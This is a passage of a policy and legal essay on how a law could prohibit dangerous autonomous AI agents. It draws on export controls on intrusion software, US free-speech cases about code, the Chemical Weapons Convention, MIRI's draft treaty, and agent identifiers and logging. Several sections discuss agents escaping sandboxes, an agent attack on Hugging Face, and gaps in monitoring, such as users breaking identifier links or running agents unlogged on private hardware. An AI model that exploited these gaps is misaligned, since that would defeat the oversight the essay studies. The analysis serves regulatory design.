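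The changes did not explicitly exempt penetration-testing tools or exploits. Bromley and Maletta find signs that some governments use the control to regulate the more advanced ones. There is a case for this, since a tool made for authorized break-ins can usually be used for unauthorized ones too.

American companies had to wait much longer for a rule. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) set it out in October 2021, along with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies export controlled items without applying for a licence if they meet its conditions. ACE covers most destinations, but exporters still need a licence for many sales to countries that raise national-security or weapons concerns, as WorldECR's *BIS publishes interim rule on surveillance / cybersecurity products* (2021) explains. ACE also does not apply if the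 exporter has reason to know that the buyer will use the item on a computer without the computer owner's authorisation.

ACE is much more usable than the 2015 draft, though it isn't simple. The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and expects it to help with only a narrow set of exports. A company has to work out where its customer is, whether the customer counts as part of a government, and what the customer plans to do. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, after a delay (Mohawk Global, 2022). The department finalized ACE that May (KPMG, *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items*, 2022).

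### What the control has stopped

Defenders of the control can point to sales that did not happen and to some sellers that changed their behaviour early. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a French company that supplied zero-day exploits to the US National Security Agency, announced after the 2013 decision that it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries.

Governments have also used the power to refuse. Bromley and Maletta collected EU figures showing that in 2017 member states granted 16 licences for intrusion-software systems and refused 13. They granted 168 for equipment that intercepts mobile phones and refused 20, so officials seem to have been more suspicious of intrusion software. The control also made it possible to act against companies and their executives. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general licence under which Hacking Team had exported to dozens of countries,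 and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher executives with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

These results are weak evidence about the trade as a whole. Nobody published a reliable count of sales before 2013, so later figures have no baseline. The EU's figures are also hard to interpret because they don't separate licences for spyware from licences for penetration-testing products. A customer refused in one country may buy in another.

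Recent evidence is discouraging. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) describes a global spyware market of 435 connected entities in 42 countries. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 spyware makers, more than half of them in India, Israel and Italy. All three countries apply the Wassenaar list, so spyware companies have not had to move beyond the control's reach to survive.

The strictness of a licensing system depends on the officials who run it. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that EU governments were still licensing surveillance exports to authorities with long records of abuse. Quartz (2026) reports that at least six member states had approved sales to about two dozen of these governments, and that only about half of the 27 had answered the request for data. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) reports that Bulgaria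 licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan, whose authorities are known to have spied on journalists. The fault lies more with the licensing decisions than with the definition, since the officials had evidently recognised the products as controlled.

The control has stopped some sales and made others riskier, but there is no good evidence that it shrank the trade in intrusion software. Its defenders have a stronger case that later changes to the control removed much of the harm to researchers. Reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it, which was the most worrying case in 2015, is now clearly exempt.

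### Where the control stands in 2026

The control remains in force and is on the list that members adopted in December 2025. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, report that companies and researchers are still unsure how far it reaches. A common question is whether it covers a tester who finds a flaw and writes an exploit to check a client's defences, but doesn't report the flaw to the software's maker. Britain published guidance on the intrusion-software entries in 2015, but no other country has yet issued a document devoted to them.

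The 2013 text did not settle how the control applies to cloud services. A foreign customer may use spyware hosted on the seller's server without ever downloading it. Governments disagree about whether that is an export and, if so, who the exporter is.

Fixing the control again would be difficult because the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member. Bromley and Maletta report that agreement has become harder since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2021 the EU gave its members a broader power over unlisted surveillance products, but no member is reported to have used it to demand a licence. Some governments have turned to voluntary commitments through the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024. It produced guidelines for the industry in November 2026, with American backing, but human rights groups said they fell short (Starks, 2026,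 *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

### The same temptation with agents

A definition of a prohibited AI agent could easily repeat the 2013 control's mistake of describing a technique that legitimate users share. The control described diverting a program from its usual path, which can be used to plant spyware or to repair a hospital's server. The agent definition would describe running a model in a loop with tools, and a company's developers can do that to fix its login page just as attackers can do it to break in.

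Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, explains that drafters like definitions based only on technical properties because nobody then has to argue about what a technology's maker or user intended. He concludes that this approach fails for software. The later repairs support him, since they worked by bringing purpose and consent back into the control.

Drafters who find agents hard to define may also want to control the tools used to make them. A statute on the Wassenaar model would restrict software for generating, directing or delivering agents, but not the agents themselves. That would cover AutoGen, mini-SWE-agent and the scaffolds in which METR runs models to measure their time horizons. A capability limit would then depend on tests that use restricted software. A further control on "technology" for developing agents might cover a researcher's private warning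 to a company that its agent can escape from its sandbox. The researcher could apply for a licence under an export control, but not under an outright ban.

Researchers explained the problem within a year of the decision, but the members took four years to agree on the main exemptions. American companies did not have a workable rule in force until more than eight years after the original text. Methods of breaking into computers changed fairly slowly in that time. If the time horizons of AI models kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double 13 times during another four-year delay.

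## Free-speech protection for code in the United States

The United States controlled exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages, long before the Wassenaar members addressed intrusion software. In the 1990s programmers challenged those controls in court as limits on free speech, and a developer could make the same argument against a ban on agent software. The Constitution's First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and it binds the states as well as Congress. Programmers write source code partly for one another to read, so it can carry ideas between people, but it also makes machines act. A student can read the hundred lines of mini-SWE-agent to learn how an agent works, then run the same lines as an agent.

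Judges first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it does, they then decide how strictly to review the law that restricts the activity. American appeals courts agree that the First Amendment can cover code, but disagree about how much a programmer has to show to get that coverage.

### Two professors and their encryption programs

Export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules imposed a licence before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. She relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. She expressed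 no view on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought encryption source code was a building tool. Judge Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but agreed with Nelson that code "has a functional purpose of controlling computers" and that the First Amendment does not protect that function. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* quotes Bright's opinion.

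The ruling lasted less than five months. In September, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The government then relaxed the export rules, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite the withdrawn opinion for its reasoning, but courts don't have to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians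 can. In his view, what the code makes a computer do matters only when the court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it.

Martin sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful, because the government had just amended them. His ruling on source code still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

### How hard the government has to work

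A law that restricts speech because of its content faces *strict scrutiny*. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would serve that interest. Few laws survive this test. In 2011 the Supreme Court used it to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to children.

*Intermediate scrutiny* applies to laws that restrict speech only as a side effect of pursuing something else. Its best-known form comes from the case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. A federal law prohibited destroying the cards. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1968 and set out four conditions for such a law:

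1. The government has the constitutional power to make it.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. It restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

Congress had the power to raise an army, and draft cards helped it run the draft. The law against destroying them applied whether a man burned his card in protest or to keep warm, and the Court saw no narrower way of keeping the cards intact.

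Later cases loosened the fourth condition. The government need not choose the least restrictive means, as long as it does not burden "substantially more speech than is necessary". But the Supreme Court has also required that the harms be "real, not merely conjectural", and that the law actually reduce them. A law against a loss of control that has not yet happened could have difficulty meeting those requirements.

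### A skeleton key for DVDs

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a restriction on code and upheld it. Film studios had encrypted their DVDs to stop people copying them. In 1999 Jon Johansen and two others wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the code with an article he had written about it. He argued that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture.

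The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits trafficking in tools for getting around such protection. The judges accepted that DeCSS was partly speech, since a programmer could learn from reading it. But the Act applied to DeCSS only because the program could make a computer decrypt a film, and the judges held that this "functional capability" was not speech. They compared the Act to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be lawful even if some of the keys were engraved with slogans.

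The government's interest in preventing unauthorised access was substantial and unrelated to suppressing ideas. Corley had not suggested a narrower way to stop the spread of a file that anyone could copy around the world in seconds. The court upheld the order against him even though his site was one of hundreds that had posted DeCSS, and the order could hardly have made the program disappear.

*Corley* remains good law, though one of its premises has weakened. The judges treated the Act as neutral because its purpose was unrelated to anyone's message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law that on its face sorts speech by subject gets strict scrutiny, whatever its purpose. A developer could argue that a ban on "agent code" sorts speech this way. That argument failed against the Act itself in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), where the federal appeals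 court in Washington, D.C. also held that the Act targets what the tools do, and applied intermediate scrutiny.

### Files that print a pistol

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D printing guns and gun parts, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the company settled an earlier dispute but continued another in New Jersey. In July 2018, that state's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing. The legislature then made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, if the recipient is in New Jersey and has no manufacturer's licence.

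After years of argument about whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the Third Circuit ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) agreed with the other circuits that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not do so automatically. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent is not covered. She rejected Martin's comparison of code to a musical score, because writing a score does not by itself make anything happen. If all code counted as speech, she reasoned, laws against spreading ransomware would restrict speech too.

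Under Krause's test, a court looks at the facts of each case:

- whether the program is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what purpose it serves
- what, if anything, it communicates

The company lost because its complaint listed file types without explaining what the files did or what ideas they conveyed. It had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those facts. Krause therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the decision as partly good news for technology companies, since another court had accepted that code can qualify as speech.

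The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider what code does. Martin considered it when weighing the government's justification, while Krause considers it when deciding whether the First Amendment applies at all. The lawyers also say that the gun files are "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), the Court then asked for a response, and the state filed it on 25 November. The request suggests that at least one justice was interested. By early December the Court had not announced whether it would take the case.

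Because of this disagreement, a scaffold's source code would get First Amendment protection from the start in Ohio, while in New Jersey its author would first have to explain what the code communicates and to whom. That should not be hard for mini-SWE-agent, which university researchers wrote in a language people can read and kept short enough for others to study. A company that distributed only an installer for a finished agent would have more trouble.

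### Publishing, running and selling

A legislature could ban publishing a scaffold's source code, running a prohibited agent, or selling access to one. The table gives the likely result for each ban under these cases.

| What the law forbids | Best free-speech argument | Likely test | Risk that the law fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a scaffold's source code | Programmers share ideas through code | Intermediate, or strict if the law also covers explanations | High |
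| Running a prohibited agent | The owner speaks through the agent's messages | Usually neither; sometimes intermediate | Low |
| Selling access to a prohibited agent | Customers have a right to receive what it writes | Intermediate at most, unless the law depends on what the agent writes | Moderate |

The ban on publication is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it stops people from sharing a text. The government would rely on Corley to argue that it objects only to what the scaffold does. But DeCSS had one main function, unlocking DVDs, and the judges in that case thought it reasonable to assume that people who got the program would use it. Most people who download mini-SWE-agent want to repair software. Whether it becomes part of a prohibited agent depends on the model, goal and permissions that someone adds later.

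The government would also struggle to show that the ban reduces the harm, because a competent programmer can write the loop in an afternoon and copies already exist worldwide. An exemption for print, like the one officials offered Junger, would make the ban nearly pointless, since a reader could type in a hundred lines from a book. Without the exemption, the law would cover textbooks. If the law also forbade explaining in English how to build an agent loop, it would restrict ordinary speech because of its subject and would probably face strict scrutiny. Requiring a licence to publish would raise the objections that Fletcher made to the encryption rules.

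A drafter could reduce the risk by borrowing from the copyright statute in Corley. That statute covers a tool only if it was designed primarily for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is knowingly marketed for that purpose. A ban with the same limits would exempt general-purpose scaffolds but still cover one advertised for building prohibited agents. It would burden far less speech but also stop far fewer agents, because people can build them just as well with a general-purpose scaffold.

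A ban on running an agent is much safer from a free-speech challenge. The Second Circuit regards a programmer's instructions to a computer as never protected, and under Krause's approach an agent that moves money or deletes files is performing a function rather than speaking. She borrows a comparison from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, but the robbery is still a crime. If the ban does not affect speech, the government needs only a reasonable link between the law and a legitimate aim.

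Some owners would have a better claim. Suppose a woman has an agent that finds local news, writes political commentary and posts it to her blog for weeks without her approval. A 24-hour limit on unattended running would interfere with her publishing, so a court might apply O'Brien's four conditions, and the law would very probably meet them. Congress can regulate commerce between the states, and agents use computers and networks across the country. Preventing break-ins and other serious harm by unsupervised software is an important interest, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence that the danger is real. The limit applies equally to a bookkeeping agent, so it is not aimed at her opinions. She could also still publish all of them if she approved the agent's work once a day.

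If the law's purpose were to prevent an irreversible escape, the government would have a harder time showing that the harm is real, because it would have to rely on a prediction. But the Supreme Court gives considerable weight to predictions about national security. In January 2025 it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and accepted that China might exploit users' data even if it had not yet done so.

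Selling access to an agent falls between publishing its code and running it. The Second Circuit considered a similar case, *Vartuli*, a year before *Corley*. The sellers of Recurrence, a program that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures, objected to registering as trading advisers. They had told customers to follow its signals "with no second-guessing". The court held that the program, sold in this way, did not produce protected speech, because customers were meant to act on the signals without using their own judgment. An agent that places the orders itself leaves even less to the customer's judgment.

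A company whose agent spends an hour researching a question and then writes a report has a better free-speech argument, since a person reads and considers the result. The law should therefore depend on what the agent does without approval, not on what it writes. A prohibition based on a system's ability to deceive people, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would be legally riskier. Deception usually uses words, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies.

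### Are a model's weights speech?

The disputes over encryption, DVDs and guns all concerned files that somebody had designed or written. A model's weights, by contrast, are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can read them to learn what their author meant. On Krause's list, weights look more like object code than source code, and most people download them to run them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

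The word "general" leaves room for exceptions. Researchers publish weights so that colleagues can check their results, and some study the numbers directly to find out how a model works. The Second Circuit accepted that even object code can inform the few people able to understand it, so a researcher who sends weights to another laboratory for such a study would have a fair claim to First Amendment coverage. But the government could still restrict the file because of what a computer does with it, as it did with DeCSS. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models looks easier to defend than a ban on publishing scaffolds. Very few people could replace the weights by training a leading model themselves, so withholding weights would do much more to prevent the harm than withholding scaffolds.

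### Are a model's outputs speech?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words and barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

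*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early ruling by one trial judge, who left the question open. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment should protect text written by AI programs. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally should, because even though software has no rights, readers have a right to receive information and people use the programs to compose their own speech. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is communicating when a model produces text, because the developer does not know what the model will write and usually does not intend any particular message.

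Volokh and his colleagues have the better argument about an essay that someone requests and reads. A law that forbade chatbots to criticise the president would plainly restrict what people may learn, whoever counts as the speaker. Salib's argument is stronger when the developer claims the chatbot's words as its own speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, when she wondered whether a platform's owners still express anything if they let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

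This debate matters less for agents than for chatbots. Much of what an agent's model writes is commands to another computer, such as an instruction to delete a file. Even if a court held that chatbot answers are speech, it could treat those commands as conduct. An email that an agent sends to a customer is a harder case, because a person reads it but the agent may have sent it without anyone's knowledge.

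### What "autonomously" would have to mean

A criminal ban on running agents could pass every free-speech test and still be struck down as too vague. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and to give police and prosecutors enough guidance that they cannot simply pick whom to charge.

Defense Distributed made this argument against New Jersey, saying that nobody could know which files "may be used" to print a gun because a file useful to one programmer can be useless to another. Krause disagreed. The statute covered a narrow class of digital instructions, and whether a given file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact. If that fact is hard to establish, the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects the defendant. A law is too vague when nobody can say *which* fact the prosecutor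 has to prove. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by.

A criminal ban on AI that acts "autonomously" is vague if it does not define the word. Suppose a programmer schedules Codex to tidy a project every Monday and never looks at the results. The programmer is guilty if "autonomously" means that nobody approved each step, but not if it means that nobody asked for the work. More evidence would not help the jury, because both sides agree about what happened. A ban on running AI unattended for more than 24 hours, with "unattended" defined, avoids this problem. Incomplete logs may make a violation hard to prove, but it is clear what the prosecutor has to prove.

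A statute that leaves "autonomously" undefined could still survive a vagueness challenge. Judges often read a vague word narrowly rather than strike down a statute, and a defendant whose conduct falls within any sensible meaning of the word usually can't argue that it is unclear when applied to other people. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in business regulations with civil penalties and in laws that punish only people who knew what they were doing. They are stricter when a vague law might discourage speech, so a loose definition would be particularly risky in a ban on publishing code.

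### Proportionality in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. It allows restrictions that are "prescribed by law", pursue a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". European courts decide whether a restriction is necessary largely by asking whether it is proportionate to its aim, rather than by choosing between levels of scrutiny. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar test.

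In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), Turkish authorities had blocked all of Google Sites, a web-hosting service, to suppress one offending site, and a doctoral student lost access to his own academic page. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, partly because the Turkish courts had not considered whether blocking the whole service was necessary. The court would probably also ask whether it was necessary to ban the publication of all scaffolds to prevent a few dangerous agents.

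Whether a scaffold counts as speech would matter less in Europe than in New Jersey. A European judge could accept that the code has some expressive value, give that value little weight, and compare it with the danger. A vague definition would also be a problem in Europe, because a restriction is not "prescribed by law" unless people can reasonably foresee what it forbids.

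## Drafting and checking a prohibition that can be enforced

Drafters of a prohibition can combine a broad ban with exceptions, lists, licences and rules of proof instead of relying on a single definition of an agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, does some of this for weapons that people can make from ordinary industrial materials.

### A broad ban with lists attached

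Phosgene gas killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A ban on all poisonous chemicals would have closed those factories, while a ban on named poisons would have missed any that chemists invented later.

The CWC therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under the text published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement. The "types and quantities" must also fit that purpose, so a plastics factory with ten times the phosgene it needs would have to justify the excess.

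Three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains poisons with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents, while Schedule 3 includes chemicals, such as phosgene, that companies may produce in large commercial quantities. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted poison is still a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it.

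This mattered after the attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The poison was a novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the schedules, which had not changed since 1997. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018. The member states adopted it in November 2019 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019), and it took effect in June 2020. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, estimates that the proposal covered at least 300 billion possible molecules. The novichok used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 was not among them. The broad ban still covered it, but that did not make Russia answer other governments' questions about the attack.

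### Copying the technique for software

An AI statute on this model might prohibit running a system that takes consequential actions without a person's approval, unless it is run for a permitted purpose. The system's passwords, spending limit and running time would have to fit that purpose. The lettings agency's repair system would be allowed if it had access to tenants' messages and one bank account, but not if it also held passwords to hundreds of unrelated computers. Schedule 1 could list software that copies itself or breaks into computers without human supervision, and Schedule 3 could list ordinary coding agents, which their makers would only have to declare.

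A rule copied from the chemical weapons ban would fail in several places. There are few innocent reasons to have a tank of nerve agent, but a coding agent's files look the same whatever its user intends, and the purpose may appear only in a prompt that the user types after the inspection and then deletes. Kelle notes that officials can struggle to tell whether even a chemical is intended as a weapon. Quantity is also weaker evidence of purpose for software, because copying it costs almost nothing.

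A list of permitted purposes could also exempt too much. The owner of Drexler's money-maximizer could truthfully say its purpose is commercial. The statute would then have to rely on the second condition and treat a system with no spending limit and no end date as a poor fit for any ordinary business. Finally, the CWC's definition depends on intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face. An AI law would need a separate duty to prevent the acts on Schedule 1, whatever the operator intended.

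### Licences, presumptions, safe harbours and annexes

*Licensing* mainly reduces over-inclusion. If systems above a threshold need a licence instead of being banned, a harmless system that crosses it can still be sold once its developer shows that it is safe. The legislature can then set a low threshold, which misses fewer dangerous systems. But licensing causes delay and depends on officials, who can be too lenient, as Bulgaria's spyware licences for Azerbaijan suggest.

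A *rebuttable presumption* is a fact that a court accepts unless the other side disproves it. It helps a prohibition catch violations it would otherwise miss because the defendant holds the evidence. For example, a statute could require courts to presume that nobody supervised a system if its operator kept no log. The operator could still present other proof of supervision, but would gain nothing by deleting the log. In the United States, such presumptions work better for licences and civil fines than for crimes, because prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

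A *safe harbour* is a description of conduct that is guaranteed to be legal. It reduces over-inclusion, and also the fear of over-inclusion that can stop a bank's lawyers from approving a useful product. A translation service could qualify by running each job in a sealed, disposable container. But people who want to evade the law will study the safe harbour closely. The man in Dublin might connect four services that each qualify, so the safe harbour should protect the suppliers but not the person who connects their services.

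*Technical annexes* hold the numbers and lists that go out of date, so an expert body can change them without reopening the whole law. Updates can correct both kinds of error by adding new dangers and removing tools that have become ordinary. *Article XV* of the CWC has a slow procedure for amending the treaty and a faster one for technical changes. A technical change passes if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no member state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, all the members decide at their next conference.

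Even the faster procedure took almost 20 months from the proposal to add novichoks to the day the change took effect. AI changes so quickly that an AI annex would need a procedure that takes weeks.

### A draft treaty

The fullest treaty text available comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and its draft treaty relies mainly on limiting computing power rather than on defining an agent.

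The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test that directly, so the parties will presume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then only has to count operations. The clause mentions no way to rebut the presumption, so a university that miscounted would start in the same legal position as a secret superintelligence project.

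The limits work as follows:

- Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, developers may train a model without approval, which amounts to a safe harbour.
- Above 10<sup>22</sup>, they need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10<sup>23</sup>, they may not give an existing model further training.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, they may not train a model at all, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, for instance for medical technology.

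The top limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they say nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Inspectors would enforce the limits through hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so the time they would need to reach the top limit is

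10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about two years.

Somebody with the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would therefore have to run it at full speed for two years to train a prohibited model.

The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, approved it. This is far quicker than the CWC's procedure, but either country could cancel a stricter limit by withholding its approval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After one year at that rate, a legal training run could match DeepSeek-V3. The draft would also restrict research, partly to slow this trend. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published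 in May, gives the same limits as the original.

The draft has a large gap as a ban on agents, because it lets people keep using existing models and its definition of training methods excludes prompting and anything else that does not change a model's weights. Someone could apparently run OpenClaw on an existing model for months without breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. They expect controls on use to be more invasive. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra suggests that such a model may be close, at least for cyberattacks.

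### Agents on other people's servers

Inspectors must find agents before they can control their use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three sources of information: identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs. All three work best when a company hosts the agent, since the host can already see its inputs and outputs.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier with one part for the system and another for the particular run. The identifier could link to safety documents, past incidents, and any agents that started the run or were started by it. If a fraudster's agent created fifty others to make scam calls, and the telephone company recorded an identifier with each call, the police could follow the links back to the original agent and, through its host, to the fraudster. A government register could connect each identifier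 to a responsible person, as vehicle registers do with number plates.

Digital signatures can make identifiers hard to forge, but users can still break the links between them. A user can copy the text of one run into a new one by hand, or combine two hosted models in their own program. Chan and colleagues concede that neither host would detect the combined system.

A model's host can log everything the model reads and writes, while a bank or shop sees only the requests it receives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording the messages that agents pass to one another and giving every copy of an agent its own identifier, so that investigators can tell the copies apart. These records help investigators reconstruct an incident, but they can help stop one only if somebody reads them in time. OpenAI had transcripts from the agents that attacked Hugging Face but did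 not know about the attack while it was happening.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, because some business customers choose services that promise not to keep logs. According to Chan and colleagues, one such Google service kept them for 72 hours. A law that depended on logs would have to override those promises and give governments a detailed record of what many people do all day.

### Agents on private hardware

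When someone runs a downloaded model at home, they can edit or delete the only full log, and the agent has no identifier unless they add one. Chan and colleagues leave this problem to future work, though they suggest a free service like the one that issues security certificates to websites. A company that rents out computers may notice thousands of agents on its machines, but it cannot see what runs on a home computer. MIRI's hardware limit would not help either, because a compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B fits on one good graphics card.

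Such an agent still leaves traces when it deals with the outside world. A bank could refuse large automated payments that lack an identifier, wherever the agent runs. The agent might avoid this check by using the bank's website as a person would. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that businesses that also serve ordinary software would find it harder to require identifiers, because that software does not have them.

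Inspectors could seize the computer and read its settings, passwords and stored files, but they first need a reason to inspect the site. MIRI's draft protects whistleblowers and lets governments request inspections at short notice. Both measures are much more useful against a company with two hundred employees than against someone working alone.

### A hundred thousand false alarms

A regulator might instead run an automatic test on every deployment it can see. Suppose a country has 10 million deployments, 1,000 of them prohibited. The test catches 99% of the prohibited ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented and generous to the test, given that Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's own study.

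| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,980 | 9,899,020 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, because permitted systems far outnumber prohibited ones. If an inspector needed two hours to check each flag, checking them all would take more than a hundred people a year. A law that automatically shut down every flagged system would stop 101 legal systems for each illegal one.

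A second test with the same accuracy would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, leaving about 980 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, since both tests may flag a backup program that looks like an agent copying itself.

Searching where violations are more likely helps more. Suppose tip-offs and declarations led the regulator to 1,000 deployments, of which 100 were prohibited. The original test would then give 99 correct flags and only 9 false ones. This is a strong argument for schedules like the CWC's, which direct inspectors to the likeliest places without limiting what the law forbids. Because some flags would still be false, the regulator should use a flag to open an investigation rather than to decide a case.

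### Doing without the line

Opponents of banning a class of systems can argue that the law does not need to identify agents. If a company's software wipes a customer's database, a court can make the company pay without asking whether the software was an agent, a service or a nightly script. Duties tied to a use, such as California's rules on dismissing workers, also apply regardless of the kind of software. Neither approach requires anyone to sort 10 million deployments, and both leave useful agents on the market.

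This argument is very persuasive for ordinary harms, but liability, like a conduct rule, acts too late for irreversible harm. It also deters very large harms too weakly, because a company worth €10 million can lose at most €10 million, and so has the same financial reason to prevent a €10 million accident as a €10 billion one. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay some of the cost in advance through premiums. But insurers have no record of past losses from which to price a loss of control over AI, and they could not pay for the worst cases.

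Duties tied to a system's use can apply earlier, for example by requiring tests before a hospital may switch the system on. But they cover only the uses that legislators thought to list, and nobody registers escape as a system's intended use.

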